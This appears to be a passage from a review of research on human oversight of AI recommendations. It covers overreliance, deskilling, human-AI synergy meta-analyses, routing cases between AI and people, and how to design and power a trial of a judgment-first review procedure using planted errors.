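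Another field experiment in lending suggests that people can correct an algorithm selectively. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, the researcher Tian Lu explains that loan evaluators who could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation did not disagree with it much more often than those who could not. However, their disagreements more often improved the decision, particularly when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. They wrongly rejected fewer borrowers without approving significantly more who defaulted. This is consistent with being better at distinguishing borrowers who would repay from those who would default, but Lu gives no figures in the interview for the size of the improvement.

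### Better screening, with overreliance unmeasured

A system can do a lot of good even if nobody knows how often it misleads its users. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and helped determine whether one or two of them should read each mammogram.

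Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant. In earlier interim results, the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

These results are strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole, but they do not show whether radiologists overlooked cancers because the AI had failed to mark them. For every 1,000 cancers, the AI group detected 67 more. With the AI, radiologists could have found 67 extra cancers and missed none that they would have found alone, or they could have found 90 extra and missed 23. In the second case, a better oversight design could save more lives by preventing some of those misses.

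The trial could not distinguish between these possibilities, because it had no record of what the same radiologists would have concluded from the same images without AI. Researchers could learn more from the cancers that appeared between screenings after the AI had rated the earlier images as low risk. They could mix those images with healthy ones and ask other radiologists to read them without AI. If these radiologists usually spotted the cancers, that would suggest that the AI's rating had contributed to the misses. It would not prove it, since radiologists also miss visible cancers when they work alone.

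### Whether reviewers keep their skill

Human oversight depends on people who can still do the task without help. A doctor who has used an AI for months may become worse at finding what it misses, even if she remains suspicious of it.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill among doctors at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced an AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors then used it in some examinations and not in others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

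| Examinations | Patients | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, and their detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall cannot be attributed to novices depending on AI.

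Loss of skill is one possible cause. Doctors used to waiting for a highlighted box might have searched the screen less actively when working without the AI. But the study was observational, and other things changed too. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have left doctors more tired or hurried. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

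When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in fewer patients than they had without it before it was introduced. This could be because the later patients were healthier or the doctors busier, or because the doctors had lost some skill and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to keep working without it, then test both groups unaided on the same recorded examinations. It would also need to follow them for longer, because three months is too short to tell a temporary change of habit from a lasting loss of skill.

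The Polish doctors had learned to find polyps, and the Allegheny County workers to assess calls, before their tools were introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start work after a tool's introduction would catch its errors equally well. The question can't be answered from either study, and these staff will eventually make up most of the workforce.

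## Whether people and AI together beat either alone

The Swedish radiologists did better with AI than without it, while the German bankers using AI did no better than the AI alone. These results don't conflict because they come from different comparisons.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, where a person does better with AI than without it, from synergy, where the pair does better than either alone. Augmentation matters most where a person has to make the decision for legal or ethical reasons. An organisation that is free to use a person, an AI or both should look for synergy, since without it either the person or the AI alone would do at least as well as the pair.

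Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the pair. Because the experiments used different scales, the team converted the results to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Researchers usually call a g of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

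Pairs beat people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). Against the better partner, they lost by 0.23 on average, with large differences between kinds of experiment:

| Experiments | Pair against the better partner, g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks, such as writing | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
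| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creation tasks is estimated from 34 effects and could be due to chance, but the gap between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI does well.

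Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference to augmentation or synergy. These results average over very different designs, so a few designs, such as the line through the maze, could still have large benefits. Results varied far more between experiments than chance would produce. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished, so the 0.64 estimate of that gain may be too high.

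The loss of 0.23 is mostly not evidence of overreliance. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. When someone accepts a wrong recommendation, the pair makes the same mistake the AI would have made alone, so that mistake doesn't make the pair less accurate than the AI. In a decision task, the pair does worse than the AI only if people reject correct recommendations more often than they fix wrong ones. Overreliance can make a pair do worse than its better member only when that member is the person, and in those experiments the pairs usually did better than the person alone.

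### When overriding the AI helps

In a task with two options, every override either corrects an error or introduces one, so:

pair's accuracy = AI's accuracy + share of cases overridden × (2 × share of overrides that are right − 1)

Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases and a reviewer overrides it on ten. The pair gets 82 right if six of those overrides are correct, but only 78 if four are. Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are correct. By this calculation, about 45% of the German bankers' overrides were correct.

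The threshold stays at one-half however good the AI is, but a better AI makes it harder to reach, because the reviewer has to find fewer errors among more right answers. This table assumes a reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors:

| AI's accuracy | Errors caught in 1,000 cases | Right answers the reviewer can reject before doing net harm | d′ at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 135 | 135 of 730 (18%) | 0.9 |
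| 90% | 50 | 50 of 900 (5.6%) | 1.6 |
| 99% | 5 | 5 of 990 (0.5%) | 2.6 |

The clinicians in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues rejected half of the wrong recommendations and 16.5% of the right ones. At those rates, they would have slightly improved on an AI that was right 73% of the time, but they would have reduced the accuracy of a 90% accurate AI to about 80%. They would probably have trusted a better AI more, but to improve on it, they would have had to reject far fewer right recommendations and still catch a good share of the errors.

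Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. The AIs were 73% accurate on both tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so in every 100 reviews they rejected four more of its correct answers than its wrong ones. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors in every 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

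These calculations treat all mistakes as equally harmful. If accepting a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, overriding is worthwhile if more than one override in 11 is right. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions, where keeping people involved may be worthwhile even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided that they prevent some of the rare but very harmful errors.

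### Newer models and conversation

Few of the systems in the 2024 analysis used generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers on systems that did, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, with an effect size of 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The 0.35 estimate uses only 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI alone, and it falls to 0.20 without eight outliers. The confidence intervals of the two analyses overlap, so it isn't clear whether the loss has changed.

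AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the analysis may contain errors they missed.

This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, though people can achieve such gains just by agreeing more often with an AI that performs better than they do. Pairs did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers treat these patterns as exploratory because they tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests.

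People may get more from a conversation with an AI than from a single piece of advice. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed answers from 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People scored 55.5% alone and GPT-4o scored 71%, but people who could talk to GPT-4o scored higher than either did alone. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 39% alone, raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers.

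Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people saw the AI's answer but could not reply to it. On average, people with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. But on every question the AI got wrong, people with the AI did worse than people without it. This is much more direct evidence of overreliance than the pooled loss. The two experiments used different questions and different AIs, so being able to converse with the AI may not explain why their results differed.

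### Feedback, and what averages leave out

In a typical experiment from the 2024 analysis, people did about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice, and never learned which answers were right, so they had little chance to find out where the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind that analysis and found that only ten included a condition with feedback on the right answers.

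| Conditions | Number of effects | Pair against the better partner, g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback whether the AI is reliable. For example, someone who sees both the AI's explanation and the right answer could learn that the AI is often wrong when it relies on a certain word.

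None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so this is only a correlation between studies. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose easier tasks, more motivated participants or AIs with more obvious weaknesses. Berger and colleagues adjusted for the features that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the results did not change. They could not adjust for unrecorded features, and the 24 effects for explanations with feedback come from at most ten papers. The experiment by Choudhury and colleagues also showed that feedback does not guarantee good judgment.

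Pooled averages do little to explain why people accept wrong advice. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 peer-reviewed studies and compared their findings without pooling them statistically. They conclude that expertise and effort spent checking protect people best against overreliance, and that explanations often fail to help. In a hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, warning people that the AI could make errors made them check more thoroughly, but stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. In a study of 9,000 people, Horowitz and Kahn found the most overreliance among those with moderate knowledge of AI. People who knew very little about AI tended to distrust it, and those who knew most relied on it most appropriately.

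Three of the studies found that people accepted advice selectively. In one, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants decided whether to end teachers' contracts. They acted on a low score more readily if the teacher's name sounded Moroccan than if it sounded Dutch. An overall acceptance rate would not show this pattern, so it is worth reading such studies individually as well as pooling them.

The studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed mostly measured agreement with wrong advice, so the factors that seem to protect against overreliance may not help people tell good advice from bad. The review also leaves out conference papers, such as the one by Bansal and colleagues.

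### Dividing the cases

In most of these experiments, the person reviewed every case, but with routing, people see only some of them. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a method for choosing which cases to send to people and tested it on fact-checking.

For each statement, the AI estimates the probability, x, that it is true. The researchers first adjust these estimates so that, for instance, 80% of the statements rated 0.8 really are true. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when x is below it, so its chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The researchers then show x to people and measure V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly at each value. The rule is:

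let the AI decide if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise, ask a person

People who used the AI's estimate perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy it. In practice, people may ignore the estimate, follow it too closely or stop trying. V(x) captures the combined result, so researchers don't need to know the cause. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI words it or which other cases they receive.

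To measure V(x), Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each while seeing x, GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer and learned after each statement whether it was true. They got 73.5% right, almost the same as GPT-4o's 73.3%, but they did better than GPT-4o on some statements and worse on others. When x was 0.5, and GPT-4o could only guess, people were right 62% of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than the AI because they rejected too many of its confident answers. They also tried less hard when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when it was certain that the statement was true than when x was 0.5.

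The researchers traced most of this underreliance to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting participants' overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their undervaluation of the AI would have added only 0.1. The loss of effort did little harm on average. In an earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues, radiologists instead judged their own information well but gave too little weight to the AI's, so the same training would not suit both groups.

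In a second experiment, about 2,000 new participants tried five ways of dividing the work. The table adds the AI alone for comparison:

| Who decides | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People, with a simplified estimate (low, middle or high) | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
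| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Routing, in which the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest, worked better than either full automation or human review of every statement. Showing people the AI's estimates for the remaining statements added almost nothing, so an organisation could leave those cases to people working alone, who would then have no recommendation to overrely on. If the law requires a person to decide every case, showing the AI's estimate is clearly better than withholding it, and a three-level signal works as well as an exact probability.

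Routing has a drawback that these averages don't show. If the AI decides every statement it rates at 0.95, one in 20 of those decisions will be wrong and nobody will review them. This may be acceptable for trivia from Wikipedia, but not for an agent about to delete a database. A company could have people review high-stakes cases even when the AI is confident, as well as cases where it is uncertain, and check a random sample of the rest to see whether the AI's probabilities are still accurate.

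In an August 2026 revision of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the results would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model at the time, which classified 86.4% of the statements correctly with web access. They assumed that people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. The share of statements worth sending to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the estimated gain over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people reviewed every statement while seeing the new model's estimates, accuracy would drop to 83.0%. The researchers also examined 20 of the model's apparent errors. In 12 of them, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous, so people would have even fewer real mistakes to find.

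## How to design a study that would settle whether an oversight design works

Few of the experiments so far are enough on their own to settle whether an oversight design works. The trial with physicians in Pakistan had no group working without AI, Buçinca and colleagues combined three forcing designs, and the heart-sound trial had only 24 people in each group. A better study would need more comparisons, more people, and errors about as rare as those reviewers see at work.

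Suppose an insurance company has an AI that recommends paying or refusing each claim, and a claims handler makes the final decision. The company wants to know whether handlers would catch more of the AI's mistakes if they recorded their own decision before seeing the recommendation. It could first run an experiment on old claims, where researchers can control almost everything, and then a trial in its offices.

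### Five arms and one set of claims

The researchers randomly assign each handler to one of four groups, or arms. The AI working alone is a fifth arm and needs no participants.

- **Person alone.** Handlers decide without AI. This unaided baseline shows how many of the AI's errors people would have made anyway.
- **AI alone.** The AI's recommendation counts as the decision, which shows whether a reviewer adds anything.
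- **Ordinary display.** Handlers see the recommendation at once and accept or reject it.
- **Oversight design.** Handlers record a decision, see the recommendation and may then revise.
- **Matched delay.** Handlers see the recommendation at once but have to wait before they can submit a decision.

The study includes a matched delay because judging first takes longer, and handlers might catch more errors just by looking at a claim for longer. Researchers can measure the extra time in a pilot study, then impose the same wait in this arm. The match is imperfect, since some handlers will study the claim during the wait and others won't. But if handlers in both arms catch equally many errors, the company could add a pause and skip the extra form.

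Giving a first answer should be the only new step for handlers in the oversight arm. If they also had to write down a reason, the trial could not show which of the two had helped.

The researchers also need to know the right decision on every claim. Three senior handlers could judge each claim separately, without seeing the AI's recommendation, and the study would keep only the claims they all agree on. Leaving out disputed claims makes the test easier than the real job, so the researchers should report how many they dropped.

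### Two hypotheses that must both hold

The company should adopt the design only if the trial supports two hypotheses: handlers who judge first accept fewer wrong recommendations than handlers with the ordinary display, and they do not accept materially fewer right ones.

Suppose a pilot finds that handlers with the ordinary display accept 60% of wrong recommendations and 90% of right ones. The company hopes to cut the 60% to 45%. If judging first only made handlers more suspicious, without changing their discrimination (d′), the same cut would also lower acceptance of right recommendations from 90% to about 82%. The limit in the second hypothesis must therefore be tighter than eight points, and the calculations here use five.

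A test for a difference cannot support the second hypothesis, because a small study can easily miss a real loss, as Yan's trial could have done. A non-inferiority test instead checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than a margin fixed in advance, here 5 points. The researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the change in acceptance of right recommendations, and the design passes only if the whole interval lies above −5 points. An interval from −4 to +2 would pass, but one from −8 to +6 would fail, even though both have the same midpoint.

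Gaube and colleagues warn that legal requirements for human oversight are hard to turn into testable criteria. These two hypotheses cover only the part of those requirements about catching errors in single decisions.

### How many people the trial needs

For the first hypothesis, the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45% if it is real, which is the study's power. They also accept a 5% chance of finding a significant difference, in either direction, if the design has no effect. The standard formula for the number of judgments in each arm is:

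n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.45, n is about 170.

The formula assumes that the judgments are independent, as they would be if 170 handlers made one each. Ten judgments from one handler carry less information, because a trusting person will tend to accept all ten. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in judgments that comes from lasting differences between people. At an ICC of 0, ten judgments from one person are worth as much as one from each of ten people, and at 1 they are worth no more than a single judgment. The number of judgments has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

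design effect = 1 + (judgments per person − 1) × ICC

If each participant sees ten wrong recommendations and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The trial then needs 476 judgments per arm, or about 48 people. The ICC of 0.2 is an assumption, which the researchers should replace with an estimate from their pilot.

The second hypothesis needs more people because five points is a much smaller difference than 15. If judging first causes no loss at all, the number of independent judgments per arm is:

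n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 565

If each handler sees 30 right recommendations, the design effect is 6.8, so the trial needs about 130 people per arm. Giving each handler more claims would hardly reduce that number, because the differences between people would remain. Even with unlimited claims, the trial would need 113 people per arm. If judging first really lowers performance by two points, the true value is only three points from the margin, and the trial needs nearly 390 people per arm.

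The benefit of judging first might also vary between claims. It might be large when the AI has overlooked a date on a form, and very small when it has misread a complicated policy. Suppose the benefit averages 15 points, with a standard deviation of 15 between claims. If every handler sees the same ten wrong recommendations, the average benefit on those ten will typically differ from the true average by nearly five points because of which claims the researchers happened to pick. Recruiting more handlers doesn't reduce this error, so the study has to compensate by making every other source of error smaller, which raises the number of handlers needed per arm from 48 to about 220. Drawing each handler's ten wrong recommendations from a pool of 40 reduces that to about 60.

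Whether the five-point margin is justified depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it is wrong on five claims in 100, cutting wrong acceptances from 60% to 45% prevents 0.75 wrong acceptances per 100 claims. A five-point loss on the other 95 claims would add 4.75 wrong rejections. Accepting that much loss makes sense only if a wrong acceptance does more than six times as much harm as a wrong rejection. A company that considered the two equally harmful would need a margin of about 0.8 points, and roughly 5,000 people per arm to test it. Few companies could run a trial that large, so when the AI is fairly accurate, a feasible study can justify an oversight design only if wrong acceptances do much more harm than wrong rejections.

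### How rare the errors should be

Ten wrong recommendations in 40 is an error rate of 25%, slightly lower than in the mammogram experiment. Sánchez cautions against applying that experiment's results directly to practice. Someone who meets an error every three or four cases has good reason to check everything. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research in which people often underestimated how reliable an imperfect system was, and other work suggesting that an aid that is right less than 70% to 75% of the time can be worse than no aid. A design tested under those conditions might seem unnecessary because people with the ordinary display are already wary.

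The evidence on how error rates affect reliance is mixed. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people trusted a more reliable system more and accepted more of its correct advice, but they rejected its wrong advice about as often as people using a less reliable system. Because nobody can predict how much a high error rate will distort behavior on a particular task, it is safest to use roughly the rate that handlers meet at work.

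Experiments on visual search give another reason to do this. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured it in a hospital. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six in the laboratory.

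The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% against 27%), though this difference could be due to chance. The setting changed along with the rarity, so some other feature of clinical work might explain part of the gap. The most obvious alternative is motivation, but the researchers point out that it should have improved detection in the clinic, where the cases seemed to be real patients. A reviewer looking for an AI's rare mistakes has a similar task, and a laboratory study in which the AI is often wrong could easily overstate how many mistakes that reviewer would catch.

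Realistic rates are expensive if each reviewer has to meet many errors. With an AI that is wrong once in 200 cases, a handler would need 2,000 claims to see ten errors. At three minutes a claim, that is 100 hours of work. The researchers can instead show each person fewer errors and recruit more people, as Anthropic did when it planted one dangerous command in each tester's session. This table gives the people needed per arm under the same assumptions as before, leaving aside differences between claims:

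| Claims per handler | Error rate | To test for fewer wrong acceptances | To rule out a five-point loss on right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, of which 10 wrong | 25% | 48 | 130 |
| 40, of which 2 wrong | 5% | 102 | 125 |
| 200, of which 1 wrong | 0.5% | 170 | 116 |

The trial already needs about 130 people per arm for the second hypothesis, which is enough to lower the error rate from 25% to 5% without recruiting more people.

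Differences between claims raise the required 102 people per arm to about 127, if the two wrong recommendations come from a pool of 40. A design that works also has to pass both tests. With 130 people per arm, it has about an 80% chance of passing each test, but only about a two-in-three chance of passing both. Around 185 people per arm, or 740 handlers in total, would raise the chance of passing both to just over 80%. That is far more than most experiments on overreliance have recruited. If the matched delay produced half the benefit of judging first, telling the two apart would take even more, over 400 people per arm.

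In the experiment on old claims, the researchers can use the AI's real mistakes instead of invented ones, which might be unusually easy or hard to spot. They can run the AI on closed claims until they have 40 mistakes, which would take about 800 claims if the AI is wrong 5% of the time and about 8,000 if it is wrong 0.5% of the time. They then choose how many of these mistakes each handler sees.

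### Feedback, pay, experience and time

Insurance handlers seldom learn soon after a decision whether it was right, so the main experiment should give no feedback. If it did, the researchers would have to choose the feedback cases carefully. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people on a medical labelling platform looked for abnormal white blood cells, which made up 20% of the images. The study varied the share of abnormal cells in the images that came with feedback. When that share was half, people missed fewer abnormal cells, although the rest of the work had not changed.

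Practice claims can have a similar effect. *Check the box!* cites earlier studies in which people who had seen a system make errors during training checked its output more carefully. All the arms should therefore have the same practice claims, with errors only if the company's own training includes them. In the main set, the researchers should place the wrong recommendations at random, to avoid a long run of correct ones at the start like the one in the mammogram experiment.

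The company should pay handlers by the hour. If it paid a fixed sum per claim, those who judged first would earn less per hour and might rush. A bonus for accuracy can reflect what mistakes cost, for example by deducting six times as much for accepting a wrong recommendation as for rejecting a right one. Without such a rule, handlers who reject many right recommendations might be following their own view of how much each mistake matters rather than judging badly.

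The participants should be people who do the job, since students might lack the knowledge to form a useful first answer. Researchers can group handlers by years of experience and randomise within each group, so that every arm gets a similar mix. They could give feedback to a random half of each arm to see whether it changes the effect of judging first. Testing this would take about four times as many people as testing the main effect if the change is as large as that effect, so a trial of this size could only suggest an answer.

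An oversight design needs a long trial at work, because a two-hour session cannot show what happens after two months. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports that most research on the experience of overseeing AI consists of short laboratory studies. The study followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing a learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors complained most about repetition and about not knowing whether their corrections made any difference. Eight people's opinions cannot show whether tired reviewers miss more errors, but they suggest that a design could work well on the first day and become a nuisance by the tenth week.

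### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should publicly register both hypotheses, the margin, the number of participants and the rules for excluding data. They should also state which result would refute each hypothesis, as Ghanem (2026) does for hypotheses about human and machine review in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. Here, a confidence interval that ruled out a fall of five points or more in wrong acceptances would refute the claim that judging first is worth the trouble.

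The analysis should include every handler in the arm they were randomly assigned to, even those who typed an arbitrary first answer to get to the recommendation. An irritating design may drive away its least patient users, and comparing only those who stayed would make the design look better than it is.

A statistical model can then allow for differences between people and between claims:

z(chance of accepting) = b₀ + b₁ × right + b₂ × design + b₃ × (right × design) + person + claim

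"Right" is 1 when the recommendation is right and 0 when it is wrong. "Design" is 1 for judgment-first and 0 for the ordinary display. b₁ is discrimination (d′) under the ordinary display, and b₃ is the change in d′ when people judge first. The last two terms are random effects, which allow for some handlers accepting more recommendations than others and some recommendations being more convincing. The model should also let the effect of the design vary from claim to claim. Otherwise the confidence interval will be too narrow, because it will ignore the uncertainty that comes from testing only 40 wrong recommendations.

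A design can fail even if b₃ is positive. If acceptance of wrong recommendations fell from 60% to 45% and acceptance of right ones fell from 90% to 84%, discrimination would rise slightly, but the 6-point drop for right recommendations would exceed the margin. The researchers therefore have to convert the model's results back into percentage points before testing both hypotheses.

### Randomising at work

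If the company randomises individual handlers, those using different designs may sit next to each other. Someone with the ordinary display may hear how a colleague caught the AI in a mistake, and start checking more. This spillover shrinks the measured effect.

Randomising whole teams prevents most of it but requires more people, because members of a team share a manager and habits. With eight handlers per team and a correlation of 0.05 between their acceptance rates, the design effect for handlers within teams is 1.35, so each arm needs about 176 handlers, or 22 teams, instead of 130 handlers. Comparing one large office with another would prove little, however many handlers they employed, because any other difference between the offices could explain the result.

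The company could instead randomise dates, so that every team uses judgment-first in some weeks and the ordinary display in others. This compares each handler's decisions under the two designs, so lasting differences between people cancel out. In the ideal case, 15 handlers who each saw 30 right recommendations under both designs could test the second hypothesis, compared with 130 per arm otherwise. But this requires that nothing carries over from one week to the next. Handlers who have spent a week forming a view before seeing the AI's may keep doing so after the form is removed, much as the judge in Dane County may have carried lessons from one case to the next. Randomising dates therefore suits a warning label better than a procedure meant to build a habit.

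If the company intends to give everyone the new design eventually, it can use a stepped design. All the teams start with the ordinary display, and a few switch each month in random order until all have switched. Every team supplies data from before and after its own switch, and in most months the researchers can also compare teams that have switched with teams that have not. They need that second comparison because the later months contain more judgment-first decisions. If the supplier improved the AI in month three, for example, researchers who compared only before and after would credit the new design with any improvement that followed. The company should keep the same version of the AI throughout if it can, and otherwise record the date of every change.

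### Planting errors: what airports have learned

Nobody knows which recommendations on live claims are wrong, so the researchers have to insert claims whose correct answers they know. Airports have done something similar for years with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without it.

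*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest study of the method. It analysed about 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a threat to 2.9% of images. The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose detection rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, so planted errors can measure real detection ability.

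However, the screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than on the planted ones. Planted errors are therefore more useful for comparing two groups than for estimating how many real errors either group will miss. The screeners' detection rate on planted images also rose over the four years, and the data don't show whether they became more skilled or just more familiar with the images. The insurer should therefore replace its test claims regularly. Ghanem also recommends rotating test sets and keeping them confidential.

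The airport's system did not record how often screeners wrongly suspected a harmless bag, and a trial of overreliance could not do without that figure. The system counted rejected bags, but many of those broke rules about liquids or electronics. So the insurer has to insert old claims with right recommendations as well as wrong ones, just as Evans and colleagues inserted 50 normal mammograms along with the 50 cancers.

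Incomplete records can also undermine a well-designed test. The US government's audit office, GAO, found that airports had not submitted all their projection results to the national database, which limited how far the Transportation Security Administration could use them to improve training.

**Do planted errors look real?** *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one airport judged 34% of 600 planted images to contain a visible flaw or show an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports an experiment with 83 screeners in which threats that lined up badly with the rest of the bag were easier to find, but it estimates that removing this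 flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

The insurer can check its own planted errors with a ratio that Ghanem proposes for any pair of a producer and a checker:

ρ = share of the AI's own errors that reviewers miss / share of planted errors that they miss

Senior staff would audit a random sample of live claims to find some of the AI's own errors. If handlers missed 60% of those and 45% of the planted ones, ρ, the ratio of the two rates, would be 1.33, and the planted errors would be too easy to catch. A trial can tolerate that if ρ is about the same in both arms. If judging first helped handlers catch only the planted errors, ρ would be higher in that arm, and results based on planted errors would overstate the benefit.

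**Do planted errors change behaviour?** *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which students searched for a rare letter among similar ones. The researchers added trials that always contained a target. In the last experiment, this raised the share of targets that students found on the ordinary trials from 68.7% to 74.4%. The improvement did not depend on telling students whether they had been right, so they were probably searching differently because targets seemed more common. In another experiment, which had two possible targets, adding trials with only one of them did not improve detection of the other.

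Becker and colleagues also cite research in which airports that used threat image projection detected more threats than airports that did not. Searching for letters is much simpler than judging claims or scanning bags, so the effect may differ in size for those tasks. But planting errors is evidently itself an oversight design, and it may improve performance only on errors like the planted ones.

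Both arms therefore need the same number and kinds of planted errors, and the number should be small. A handler who decides 250 claims a week with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time already sees about 12 errors, so two planted ones make little difference. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, two planted errors a week would more than double the total. To estimate how much the planting itself affects handlers' decisions, the company could leave some teams without planted errors and audit a sample of their decisions instead.

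### Keeping planted errors harmless

The safest test claim is a copy of a closed one, with an invented name and policy number. The handler sees it in the usual queue. The decision goes to a separate database instead of the payment system, so nobody gets money or a letter of refusal. The researchers have to test this separation before the trial begins. In a job like that of the ZeroEyes analysts, a planted alert must be unable to reach a school or the police, even if an analyst confirms it and tries to phone them.

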